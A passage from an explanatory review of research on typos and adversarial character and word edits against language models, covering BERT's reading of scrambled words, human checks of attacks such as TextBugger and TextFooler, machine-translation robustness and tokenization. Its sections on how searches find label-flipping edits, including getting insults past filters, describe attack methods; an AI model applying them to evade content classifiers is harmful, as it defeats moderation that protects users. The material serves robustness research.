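The overall accuracy probably overstates how well BERT would do on scrambled text, because BERT saw all the other words in their normal spelling. In a fully scrambled sentence the context is scrambled too, which is what makes the sherpas example difficult. It is also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from context. A program that always chose "from" over "form" would usually be right, because "from" is far more common. Sperduti and Moreo found almost no correlation between a word's frequency and BERT's accuracy (0.099), but this doesn't measure how well such a program would do.

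Taken at face value, BERT's errors amount to about 87,000 words, or roughly one in every 1,100 words of the corpus. Random scrambling would therefore seldom make a short review ambiguous, but a search can pick out the few words that scrambling does make ambiguous.

### What training on sorted text cost

Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia. One read normal text, one read text with the inner letters of each word sorted, and one read text with all the letters in each word sorted. They left words of up to three letters unchanged. They then tested each model on eight standard language tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase and grammar, with the test texts sorted the same way as its training text.

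| Training text | Training steps | Average score | Grammar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500,000 | 0.712 | 0.195 |
| Inner letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.675 | 0.106 |
| Inner letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.709 | 0.138 |
| All letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| All letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.694 | 0.083 |

The model that read text with sorted inner letters nearly caught up with the normal model after four times as much training. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that sorting the inner letters hides information but keeps most of it, while sorting all the letters destroys some of it. This seems plausible, but the normal model stopped at 500,000 steps and might also have improved with more training.

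Small differences between these scores are also somewhat suspect, because after 500,000 steps the model given fully sorted text scored higher than the one given inner-sorted text, even though fully sorted text contains strictly less information.

The loss was largest on the grammar task, in which the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. This may be because sorting breaks up endings such as "-ing", as when "walking" becomes "waiklng". All three models did poorly on this task, though, and Sperduti and Moreo suggest that short training and untuned settings contributed.

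The experiment suggests that the order of a word's inner letters carries little of the information that most of these tasks need, at least in English. It doesn't show that a model can read misspellings. Each word always had the same sorted form, so the model could learn "waiklng" as a fixed substitute for "walking", whereas a typist or an attacker produces a different scramble each time.

### Names, numbers, negations and short words

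Readers can recover an altered word from context only if the context rules out the alternatives, and it seldom rules out another number. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) replaced characters with similar-looking ones. One of their sentences was about a shutdown that affected 3,000 workers and would cut output by about 4,320 cars. In the altered version, the figures were 3,080 and 4,370, and nothing in the sentence shows that they are wrong. Eger and colleagues note that people found numbers especially difficult to recover.

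Number words can have the same problem. BERT got "could you give me your number there?" wrong because it preferred "three" to "there". Either word makes a reasonable question, and Sperduti and Moreo say that some of their examples look difficult even for people.

Names are hard because so many of them are possible and a reader may never have seen the right one. A famous name survives a typo ("Hilter"), but if a stranger's name loses a letter, what remains may look like another perfectly good name. "Enquire" collides with "Enrique", and BERT chose correctly between them only 47.5 percent of the time. In "I enquire, as I sit down on the floor beside him", it preferred the name. (This version of BERT ignores capital letters, which would have helped a human reader.)

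Pruthi and colleagues found that altering names can also change the correct answer. One version of their spelling corrector replaces any word it doesn't recognize with a neutral word such as "a". On sentence pairs without misspellings, this version lowered BERT's accuracy at recognizing paraphrases from 89 to 84 percent because it altered some correctly spelled names. Two sentences about different people are not paraphrases, so this task depends on details that sentiment classification does not require.

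Negations often depend on very few letters. Negative words longer than "not" give readers more letters to recognize them by. One review in Asthana and colleagues' collection describes a viewer as "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". DeepWordBug changed the word to "dissatAsfied", which is still clearly negative. BAE, an attack that replaces whole words, changed it to "satisfied". Deleting the first three letters would have the same effect, so a limit on edit distance alone would have to be very tight to exclude this change.

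The risk of changing a short word's meaning depends on the kind of edit. Scrambling the inner letters can't alter a word of three letters or fewer, and such words make up about 44 percent of the British National Corpus. But short words are among the riskiest to change with other edits. Replacing one letter of "not" can give "now", "nor", "net" or "hot", and few letters remain to show which word the writer meant.

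### What happened when people read the altered text?

In Pruthi and colleagues' check, 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unchanged ones. The check rightly used only attacked reviews that had fooled the classifier, and the unchanged reviews provide a useful baseline for how often the test fails without an attack. But the sample is small, so the true rate for attacked reviews could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to over 99 percent (95 percent confidence interval).

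Pruthi and colleagues chose sentiment and paraphrase detection as their tasks because, they say, one or two single-character edits don't change the correct label in either. The check covered only sentiment, so this is an assumption for paraphrases. It is less safe there because changing a name or number can change whether two sentences mean the same thing.

In a larger study of TextBugger, Li and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 500 original and 500 altered texts sampled from film reviews and online comments. The workers gave 94.9 percent of the altered texts their original label. Nearly all the mistakes, in both the original and altered sets, were on a few ambiguous texts, which suggests that the attack did not cause them. TextBugger sometimes replaces whole words, so the figure doesn't apply to misspellings alone.

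Asthana and colleagues got a far less favourable result. They used twelve attacks, some changing characters and others changing words, and had five people rate each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5 for sentiment or abusiveness. Only 67.6 percent of the texts kept their label, with about 81 percent for abusive comments and about 50 percent for sentiment. No single attack preserved the label in more than 73.9 percent of cases.

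It's hard to believe that typos in a few words reverse the sentiment of half the texts, and the method probably explains part of the gap. A positive or negative text counted as having lost its label if the median of its five ratings was exactly 3, so a lukewarm review could fail without seeming to reverse its sentiment. People also rated only the altered texts, so we can't tell how many of the originals would have failed. Attacks succeed most easily on texts that the classifier was already unsure about, and people may be unsure about many of the same texts.

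Of these three studies, the only one limited to misspellings is small, and the largest has no comparison group. One or two well-placed typos probably don't change the sentiment of most reviews, but the 96 percent rate has not been established for every attack.

Eger and colleagues tested something stricter, which was whether people could restore the text itself. Six people with native or near-native English retyped sentences in which up to 80 percent of the characters were lookalikes. In every condition they got at least 93 percent of the characters right on average. When the lookalikes were just letters with accents or similar marks, people restored 75 percent of the sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5 percent for sentences with no changes at all. (Copying mistakes, such as the wrong kind of quotation mark, account for the imperfect score on clean text.)

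This is strong evidence that people can read accented letters, but accented letters keep their identity and position, while swapped or deleted letters do not. Even with 93 percent of characters correct, as many as a third of five-letter words could be wrong, because a single wrong letter makes the whole word wrong.

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, drew on earlier research to list ten kinds of edit that people should be able to read, such as removing vowels or cutting off a word's last letter. They included full scrambling for completeness but didn't assume that people read it well. They did assume this when only a word's inner letters are scrambled, though their own example, "Aadrreavsil aacttks are hmarsels" ("Adversarial attacks are harmless"), takes some effort to read.

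### Stricter tests of word-replacing attacks

Attacks that replace words with synonyms preserved meaning less well than claimed when researchers questioned people more carefully. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler scored 3.28 out of 5 and another attack 2.70, both well below the 4 the researchers required. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

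The tighter limits cut TextFooler's success rate to below 20 percent and raised its ratings to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three collections of reviews. Much of the models' apparent weakness had come from changes that altered the meaning.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* extended this to nine word-replacing attacks and 378 participants. People identified the right sentiment for 71.86 percent of the attacked texts and 88.78 percent of the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33 percent of the attacked texts and 21.43 percent of the originals. Here too, people labelled texts correctly just as often when more words had been replaced, even though those texts seemed less clear and further from the original meaning.

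People correctly labelled 87.5 percent of the texts altered by the best attack, but only 55.4 percent of those altered by BAE. Yet BAE had the highest embedding similarity of the attacks on news items in the previous chapter's table. The two studies used different texts, but the contrast is a good reason not to use a similarity score in place of human readers.

These results do not transfer directly to typos. Readers assume that a correctly spelled replacement, such as "motorbike", is the intended word, but they try to correct a non-word such as "amateirish". Misspellings are therefore easier to notice but also easier to undo, and the study of nine attacks excluded them for these reasons. The exception is a typo that produces another real word, which works like a word replacement and may change the meaning in the same way.

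### Which edits should a test allow?

Researchers disagree about how strictly to limit an attacker's edits. Pruthi and colleagues allow edits only to the inner letters of longer words, so that people can still understand the sentence. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who built Charmer, see such limits as an attempt to preserve the meaning of every word, which they consider unnecessary if the whole sentence keeps its meaning.

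Protecting every word makes sense partly because a program can check whether an edit touched a first letter but can't reliably check whether a sentence has kept its meaning. An attack's search will also tend to find any permitted edit that changes the meaning. The limits on which letters may be edited are based partly on reading experiments, which found that changes to inner letters slow readers least.

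Abad Rocamora and colleagues answer that real attackers don't follow these rules. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter will insert a space or change a first letter. A test that forbids such edits can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Their position also fits the task, because a reader can miss one word of a twenty-word review and still know whether the critic liked the film.

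The weak point in this argument is that the search targets the word the classifier depends on most, rather than a random one, and people will often depend on that word too. If "the acting is amateurish" loses its last word, no sentiment is left. Abad Rocamora and colleagues support their claim with small edit distances and high embedding similarity, but neither measure can show whether the meaning survived.

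Even strict limits on character edits don't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Pruthi and colleagues' rules allow inserting one inner letter, which can turn "an immoral film" into "an immortal film". A ban on edits that create another real word, as in HotFlip and CharSwap, would block that change but still allow "dreay", which could be a misspelling of either "dreary" or "dreamy".

For sentiment and similar tasks, the looser rule seems reasonable if people then label the altered texts, with unaltered ones mixed in for comparison. It suits translation much less well because a translation system has to render every word. If readers can no longer tell which word the writer meant, there is no single correct translation to judge the system against.

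## How badly do misspellings damage machine translation?

In tests similar to Belinkov and Bisk's, newer translation systems handle misspelled text much better than earlier ones did, though some languages and some kinds of error still cause trouble. Belinkov and Bisk's experiments were the main reason for the common view, held for years, that translation systems break down on misspelled text.

### Three systems on TED talks

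Belinkov and Bisk added misspellings to transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, then had three neural systems translate them into English. Char2char reads a text character by character, Nematus reads pieces of words, and charCNN reads whole words but builds its representation of each word from the letters. They trained charCNN themselves on clean TED talks and used ready-made German and Czech versions of the other two.

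All three systems can use parts of a word they have never seen, such as the "Haus" in a rare German compound. One might expect this to help with typos too. These are the BLEU scores:

| Language and system | Clean | Natural errors | Internal swap | Neighbouring key | Middle scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 9.71 | 1.71 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 8.37 | 1.02 |
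| German, char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 5.46 | 0.28 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 5.16 | 0.29 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 10.20 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 6.67 | 1.50 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 11.42 | 3.90 | 2.88 | 4.24 | 0.25 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 11.88 | 2.94 | 1.41 | 4.09 | 0.66 |

With one swap in every word of four or more letters, Nematus lost nine tenths of its score on German. CharCNN held up best against swaps but still lost about three quarters of its score in each language.

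The table doesn't show which kind of error is worst, because each kind altered a different share of the words. Swaps and middle scrambles don't change words of three letters or fewer, whereas the neighbouring-key rule replaces a letter in every word, even "in" and "der". Natural errors replaced only 40 to 51 percent of the words in the test texts.

This probably also explains why Nematus scored higher on middle scrambles than on single swaps, even though swaps should be milder. Randomly shuffling the two inner letters of a four-letter word leaves them in place half the time, while a swap always changes the word unless the two letters are the same.

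The full scramble is the least informative condition because people would struggle to read such text too. A score near zero is therefore hardly a failing of the system.

### A sentence that a German speaker could read

Belinkov and Bisk gave a jumbled German version of the Cambridge message to a native speaker who didn't know the message. The speaker translated all of it correctly. The table shows the opening words and part of each translation.

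| | Text |
|---|---|
| Jumbled German | Luat eienr Stduie der Cambrdige Unievrstiät speilt es kenie Rlloe |
| German speaker | According to a study from Cambridge university, it doesn't matter |
| char2char | Cambridge Universtätte is one of the most important features |
| charCNN | it's a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling |
| Nematus | Luat eienr Stduie der Cambrant Unievrstilt splashed it kenie Rlloe |
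| Google Translate, February 2018 | After being stubbornly defiant, it is clear to kenie Rlloe |

Nematus mostly copied the words it couldn't translate, so an English reader would see that something had gone wrong. CharCNN produced ordinary English words unrelated to the German, which is arguably worse because the user may not realize that the translation is wrong.

This example involves only one reader and one sentence, and the message is famous because people can read it. Belinkov and Bisk did not ask anyone to translate the misspelled TED talks. Their claim that people would have no trouble with such text therefore depends mostly on the reading experiments, which tested milder changes.

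### How dense were the errors?

Ordinary writing contains far fewer misspellings than these test texts. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) cites an estimate that 2.18 percent of the English words are misspelled in one part of MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations. Belinkov and Bisk's natural errors were roughly twenty times as frequent. Their swaps also changed far more words than the CharSwap attacks described earlier, which altered at most three per sentence.

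The BLEU scores in the table therefore come from a stress test and are a poor guide to how well a typical email would be translated. But Belinkov and Bisk also varied the share of altered words in German, and they report substantial losses for Nematus and char2char even with small amounts of noise.

Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) tested much lighter noise in a parallel study, *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*. They swapped neighbouring letters in German news texts with a probability of 5 percent at each position, which alters roughly one six-letter word in four. A system that reads pieces of words fell from 31.6 to 19.8 BLEU, and one that reads characters fell from 30.7 to 25.0. Scrambling the inner letters of every word reduced the scores to 3.6 and 5.4.

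The older systems were fragile even when most words were intact, though much less fragile than one would think from the headline figures. Systems that read characters handled light noise noticeably better, but heavy scrambling hardly any better. Given a fully scrambled sentence about Mr Modi's five-day trip to Japan, the character-reading system produced "Hear is a member of the United States of America" and then repeated the country's name.

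### Errors that people make

Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word for which they had a recorded misspelling. Their German list has just 1,344 words but covered 40 percent of the test text, so it must consist largely of common words. It covered only 25 percent of words longer than four letters. A real writer might misspell a few of the listed words, but surely not all of them every time.

Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. Of these, 34 percent were phonetic misspellings and 32 percent left out a letter. The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and added letters.

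| Kind of error | Correct | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Tut | Tud |
| Sound | sieht | zieht |
| Omission | erfahren | erfaren |
| Omission | selbst | sebst |
| Verb form | wohnt | wonnen |
| Swap | Eltern | Eltren |

"Tud" is a natural slip because German speakers pronounce a final "d" as "t". None of the four synthetic rules imitates spelling by sound or leaves out letters, so they miss the two most common kinds of error in the sample. The percentages are rough, though, because the sample has 40 examples, and learners of German wrote part of the source material.

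Some of these errors are real words. If "sieht" ("sees") is misspelled as "zieht" ("pulls"), a system that translates it as "pulls" has correctly translated what is written.

Belinkov and Bisk tested spell checking as a remedy. They ran the misspelled texts through Google's spell checkers, accepted the first suggestion for every error detected, and then translated the results with Google Translate.

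| Language | Clean text | Natural errors | After spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spell checking recovered about a third of the lost points in German and less than a fifth in French. In Czech it made the results slightly worse. The Czech checker often offered a long list of possible word forms, and the first was presumably often wrong. A person choosing from the list would do better, but would have to know what the text was meant to say.

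### Newer systems on a similar test

Peters and Martins asked whether the old conclusion still held for large translation systems and language models. They took FLORES-200, a standard set of sentences with reference translations, and altered 10 to 100 percent of the words by swapping, dropping or doubling letters or by hitting a neighbouring key. They then translated between English and each of German, French, Portuguese and Korean.

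Peters and Martins scored the translations with COMET, which is trained on human ratings and is the measure Huang and Baldwin attacked. COMET also takes the source sentence as input. Peters and Martins gave it the clean version, so the misspellings could lower the score only by changing the translation.

For each system and kind of error, they fitted a straight line to the loss:

COMET(clean) − COMET(altered) ≈ b × p

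Here p is the share of altered words, so b is the number of points the system would lose if every word contained an error. These are the results for German to English:

| System | Parameters | Clean score | Loss: swap | Loss: dropped letter | Loss: doubled letter | Loss: neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 74 million | 88.2 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 35.2 | 64.5 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 89.3 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 4.0 | 20.2 |
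| Tower | 7 billion | 89.6 | 28.5 | 19.3 | 4.1 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 89.6 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 9.2 |

OPUS is a small system trained from scratch for one pair of languages, which is the older approach. NLLB is a translation system that covers 202 languages. Tower is a language model adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose OpenAI model. Peters and Martins used a version of GPT-3.5 from late 2023.

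The four systems score within 1.5 points of each other on clean text, but with a swap in every word, OPUS would lose three quarters of its score and GPT-3.5 about a twentieth. All four were tested on the same sentences, so an easier test can't explain the newer systems' success. Peters and Martins describe no rule against moving the first and last letters, so some of these swaps are of the kind that slows human readers most.

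The lines also give a rough idea of the damage at realistic error rates. With swaps in 2 percent of the words, OPUS would lose about 1.3 points and GPT-3.5 less than 0.1. With swaps in 10 percent, the losses would be 6.6 and 0.4. For comparison, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, treat only COMET differences above 0.5 as meaningful. By that standard, typos at the rate found on Reddit would still matter for the small system but not for GPT-3.5. (A straight line fitted to rates of 10 percent and more may be somewhat off at 2 percent.)

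For French to English, Peters and Martins also measured fluency. NLLB and GPT-3.5 still produced fluent English with more swaps in the French, even where translation quality fell. A user who knows no French can't judge such a translation by how well it reads, so the "crude oil" problem hasn't entirely gone away.

### What explains the improvement?

None of the openly available systems in the comparison used a technique designed to make it robust to misspellings. GPT-3.5's training is secret, so we can learn little from its results about why systems perform as they do on misspelled text, but the other systems' results offer some clues.

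Architecture is unlikely to explain why NLLB and Tower are far more robust than OPUS. All three are Transformers that read pieces of words. NLLB and OPUS have separate parts for reading the source and writing the translation, while Tower is a single language model. Yet neither NLLB nor Tower is consistently more robust than the other.

Better explanations might be size, since OPUS is so small, or the number of languages a system covers. To test both, Peters and Martins added M2M, an earlier multilingual system with 1.2 billion parameters, and a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion. The smaller NLLB handled swaps about as well as the 3.3-billion version. But M2M did nearly as badly as OPUS, so neither a billion parameters nor many languages is enough to make a system handle swaps well.

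An even smaller NLLB model, with 600 million parameters, fell in between. Its size could explain this, but its developers trained it to imitate a model with 54 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The remaining possible causes are the training data and the details of training. Huge collections of web text contain many typos, and a model that has often seen "teh" in place of "the" could learn to treat them alike. This is plausible, but Peters and Martins didn't test it, and they say further work is needed to find the cause.

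### Social media posts

Synthetic typos allow a controlled comparison, but they don't match how people write. On the MTNT posts, GPT-3.5 again did best, with a COMET score of 81.3 from English to French against 77.5 for OPUS. These posts have no corrected version, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from misspellings and how much from slang or unfamiliar topics.

Peters and Martins used MultiLexNorm, which pairs social media posts, mostly from Twitter, with versions that people have cleaned up. About 7 percent of the English words differ between the two versions. They translated both versions into German and used a model to estimate the quality of each translation without a reference translation. OPUS scored 6.5 points lower on the raw posts than on the cleaned-up ones, NLLB 2.7 points lower, Tower 1.7 and GPT-3.5 1.2.

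On the posts, the models rank as the synthetic tests suggest, but the gap is much smaller. When translating English with synthetic letter swaps into German, OPUS loses about 19 times as many points as GPT-3.5. On the posts, it loses about six times as many. The two quality scores aren't quite the same, and the posts contain other irregular writing besides typos. Still, the results suggest that swapped letters are a rather easy case for GPT-3.5 and that its advantage on real posts is more modest.

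Correcting the text before translation has also become less useful. When at least half the English words contained synthetic errors, a correction model with 1.2 billion parameters raised the COMET score of OPUS's French translations by more than 40 points but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. On the Reddit posts, it made all four systems' translations worse, probably because there were too few misspellings for its corrections to outweigh its own mistakes.

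It is less obvious how to translate such a post well. Nishimwe and colleagues compared the instructions for human translators of four collections of social media text. All four called for corrected spelling and grammar, but they differed on deliberate irregularities. One renders the French "ouiii" as "yesss", while another removes repeated letters.

A system that writes a plain "yes" therefore loses points on one test and gains them on the other without being any more or less robust. Nishimwe and colleagues found that language models scored higher when given instructions that matched the test. The problem hardly arises for ordinary typos, because everyone agrees that the translation should be spelled correctly. Heigold and colleagues also considered in 2017 whether corrupted text should have a corrupted translation, and decided that the translation should convey the intended meaning.

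### Tests of language models since 2024

In *Can Large Language Models Learn Translation Robustness from Noisy-Source In-context Demonstrations?*, Pan, Leng and Xiong (2024) altered one character in 30 percent of the words in Chinese sentences. Qwen-14B-Chat's BLEU score for translation into English fell from 24.25 to 13.51. With three clean example translations in the prompt, the score fell from 26.04 to 17.20.

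Examples with the same kind of error helped a little more than clean ones. Another model, Baichuan2-13B-Chat, scored 20.64 on the altered sentences with five clean examples and 22.35 with five misspelled ones.

These losses are large, but the altered characters are not really comparable to letters, because a Chinese character usually stands for a whole syllable with its own meaning. Pan and colleagues replaced characters with others that sound the same, which imitates a common typing error but puts another meaningful character into the sentence. Readers may well recover the intended character from context, but Pan and colleagues didn't test this.

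Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, took more care to make their typos realistic. Their program, MulTypo, uses the keyboard layout of each language, never changes the first letter of a word, and swaps two letters only when a typist would type them with different hands. It also leaves numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words. In six of the seven languages they describe testing, all but Arabic, readers judged these typos significantly more natural than typos made without regard to the keyboard.

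They compared MulTypo with those simpler typos and with edits taken from Wikipedia's history, using Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. These are its translation scores, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi:

| Typos per 100 words | Simple typos | MulTypo | Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.47 | 35.35 | 35.20 |
| 40 | 30.16 | 31.39 | 28.12 |
| 70 | 24.21 | 29.68 | 22.47 |

At ten typos per hundred words, the source of the typos makes almost no difference. At 70, the model translates text with realistic typos much better than text with simple ones, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because its training data contained similar typos. But the Wikipedia edits, which real people made, lowered the translation scores most at every rate. Some of those edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, so even a correct translation of the edited text would score lower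 against the original reference, which explains part of the drop.

Typos can also occur in the instructions that accompany the text. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that spelling errors did the most harm of the errors it tested in users' prompts. They mostly made models worse at following instructions: they added unwanted text or answered in the wrong language, for example. The translations themselves suffered little, and the choice of prompt mattered more than nearly all realistic errors.

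All the models in these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Current flagship models would probably lose less translation quality, particularly in well-resourced languages.

### Which languages and errors remain difficult?

Misspelled Korean caused the clearest drop in translation quality in Peters and Martins' results. They altered individual jamo (Korean letters), as a typing error would, and GPT-3.5 lost 20.9 points translating Korean into English when every source word contained a swap. It lost between 4.4 and 6.8 points translating the other languages into English. It lost only 4.8 points translating misspelled English into Korean, so the difficulty is in processing misspelled Korean rather than generating Korean.

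The way the model splits Korean into tokens doesn't explain the damage well. After swaps, GPT-3.5's tokens overlapped more with those of the clean text than NLLB's did (39.5 percent, compared with 27.6), yet GPT-3.5 lost nearly as many points. Korean readers might also struggle with this text, since swapping jamo may do more harm than swapping letters in English, but Peters and Martins didn't check.

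Zhao and colleagues found larger losses in several languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. With ten typos per hundred words, the Gemma models lost 9 to 12 percent of their average score in Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Russian, but less than 3 percent in French and German. These averages include reasoning and comprehension tasks as well as translation. A shortage of data can't fully explain the difference, because there is plenty of Russian text online.

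On the translation task alone, the Gemma models handled typos better when translating from English than into it. The typos are always in the source text, so this mainly compares misspelled English with misspelled text in other languages. Tower shows the same pattern with swaps, losing 19.4 points from English to German and 28.5 from German to English. NLLB shows the reverse. Language models learn largely from English text, which would make them better at recognizing English typos, while NLLB learned from translations in many languages.

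Translation systems can sometimes recover from typos even in languages with little training data. *Lius* (2026) gives examples from a system for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. The system translated "emudian", a misspelling of "kemudian" ("then"), as the appropriate phrase "abis itu". When whole words were missing, it sometimes inserted unrelated ones. These are a few selected examples, so they don't show how often either happens.

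The damage also depends on the kind of edit. In every language pair except Korean to English, neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-3.5's scores the most and doubled letters the least. Swaps usually did less harm than dropped letters. The order of difficulty is partly the same for human readers, who also find replaced letters harder than swapped ones. Swaps lowered OPUS's scores about as much as neighbouring-key errors did.

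Some errors remove information that no system can recover from the text. Heigold and colleagues tried Google Translate in February 2017 on a sentence that begins "I used my card ot purchase a meal no the mneu". The system translated "no" as "nicht" ("not"), though a reader would see that the writer meant "on". But the character swaps had also changed a price from $10.74 to $1.074. The translation kept the wrong figure, and Heigold and colleagues accept that a human translator would probably have done the same.

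## Why do models fail on words that people can read?

Readers can recover most misspelled words, though perhaps not a misspelled price. "Doctro" has all the letters of "doctor", and an English reader quickly sees what the writer meant. Whether a model can use those letters depends partly on the tokens it receives.

### One typo in four kinds of model

| What the model reads | "doctor" | "doctro" |
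|---|---|---|
| Whole words | doctor | the placeholder for unknown words |
| Subwords (mBERT) | doctor | doc + tro |
| Subwords (GPT-4o) | doctor | doct + ro |
| Subwords (Llama 3.2) | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| Characters | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |
| Bytes (ByT5) | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

The subword and byte examples come from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), which compares tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

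A model that reads whole words loses every letter of "doctro" and has only the other words to go on.

The pieces a subword model receives cover every letter of a misspelled word, but the model has rarely seen them together. It learned a great deal about the token "doctor" during training, and the typo "doctro" replaces that token with others, such as "do", "ct" and "ro". A piece like "doc" would be a useful hint, but "ct" and "ro" mean very little. The model also doesn't see how a token is spelled. It receives the token's number in a list and looks up a vector of numbers for it, so it can connect "do", "ct" and "ro" to "doctor" only if it has learned from its training text that the sequence resembles that word.

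When "doctor" is mistyped as "doctro", a character-level model still receives all six letters, but the last two are swapped. This matters because the model recognizes words by sequences of letters, and the typo changes some of them. "Doctor" contains four three-letter sequences (doc, oct, cto and tor), and only the first two remain in "doctro". A byte-level model is affected in the same way for plain English letters, because each letter is one byte. In other scripts a letter can take two or more bytes, so one typo may change several tokens.

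### Why finer units gave an attacker more room

In Pruthi and colleagues' worst-case test, which searches for the most damaging edit, models that see letters mostly did worse than models that don't, even though seeing letters would seem to help with typos. The table shows accuracy at classifying film reviews, in percent.

| Input | No edit | Worst swap | Worst insertion | Worst edit of any kind |
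|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| Characters | 70.3 | 53.6 | 33.8 | 32.6 |
| Words and characters | 80.5 | 63.9 | 57.8 | 56.6 |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3 | 64.1 | 46.2 | 45.8 |

Pruthi and colleagues attribute these failures to the number of different inputs an attacker can give a model. There are about 200 ways to insert a lower-case letter inside "beautiful". A word model turns nearly all of them into the same unknown-word placeholder, so the attacker can do little more than choose which word to erase. A character or subword model receives a different input for each misspelling, so the attacker can keep trying them until one changes the label.

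The differences between the columns support this explanation. If almost every misspelling erases the word for the word model, the type of edit should hardly matter, and insertions lower that model's accuracy by only 4.3 points more than swaps do. The gap is 19.8 points for the character model and 17.9 for BERT. When the attacker can only swap letters, which leaves few options, the character model loses about as much accuracy as the word model (16.7 points and 14.9).

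So the word model isn't better at reading misspellings. It can't read them at all, and gets the review right only when the remaining words are enough. The advantage also belongs to the worst case. With light random swaps, Heigold and colleagues' character-based translation system lost fewer points than their subword system. (BERT differs from the other three models in much more than its input, so the comparison between words and characters is the cleaner one.)

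### Are unfamiliar pieces enough to cause the failure?

A typo changes both the letters in a word and how a subword model's tokenizer groups them. Researchers can test the effect of grouping alone by giving a model correctly spelled text split into unusual pieces, such as "y" and "oung" for "young".

Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this on 20 benchmarks. Models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4 percent of their normal performance when the text was split at random, and 90.8 percent when every character was a separate token, although they had never seen such splits in training. This agrees with Qwen3-30B's small loss on randomly split mathematics problems.

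The same study found that models without instruction training also work out what the text means, but they treat the odd pieces as spelling mistakes, imitate them, and drift into nonsense. The tokenizer can't explain why these models differ from instruction-trained ones, since both receive the same text split into the same pieces. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) applies the same kind of test beyond English and finds that models are less robust in some languages than in others.

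Unfamiliar pieces therefore do some harm, but a capable model can usually work out the word from them if the letters are right. A typo is harder because the pieces no longer spell the word.

### Character noise and word noise

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) argue that tokenization explains why models differ so much in their response to typos. They tested nine sentence encoders, the models that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. In one condition they swapped each character for a random one with probability ε, and in another they deleted each word with probability ε. They then measured how well the encoders' similarity scores still matched human ratings.

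| Noise | Share of normal score kept, across the nine models |
|---|---|
| 10% of words deleted | 87–89% |
| 30% of words deleted | 63–65% |
| 10% of characters replaced | 51–63% |

The models respond almost identically to missing words but differ in how they respond to wrong characters. The greater damage from character noise doesn't fully explain this difference, because deleting 30 percent of the words lowers the scores nearly as far and the models still stay within two points of one another.

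Tao and colleagues summarize each model's decline with a curve:

score at ε / normal score ≈ e^(−kε)

A larger k means a faster decline. Across all nine models, k ranges from 1.41 to 1.57 for word noise and from 5.68 to 8.70 for character noise. A second comparison, on 18 language models, measured how much the noise changed next-token probabilities. The models again differed more under character noise, though the gap between the two kinds of noise was smaller. The standard deviation across models was 4.8 percent of the mean for character noise and 2.0 percent for word noise.

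The proposed explanation is that deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the other tokens unchanged, while changing a character makes the tokenizer split the whole word again. Tokenizers split words differently, so models with different tokenizers receive differently damaged input. Among encoders that share a tokenizer, the variation under character noise fell from 14.2 percent to 5.6 percent in one group and 8.6 percent in another. This fits the explanation, but models with the same tokenizer often have much else in common. For instance, the two smallest encoders are versions of the same design.

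In another test, Tao and colleagues corrupted the same share of characters in longer and longer runs. Runs of twelve characters disturbed about half as many tokens as single-character corruptions, and the variation between models fell from 14.3 to 5.6 percent. But longer runs also damage fewer words, so the test changes more than the tokenization.

According to the paper, changing one character disturbs 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word disturbs 1.0 to 1.7, so the character edit disturbs roughly two or three times as many. The paper also reports that character noise disturbs the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word noise, but that figure overstates the effect of one typo because character noise hits more words at the same rate. Replacing 10 percent of characters hits about 41 percent of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), while deleting 10 percent of words hits only 10 percent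 of them.

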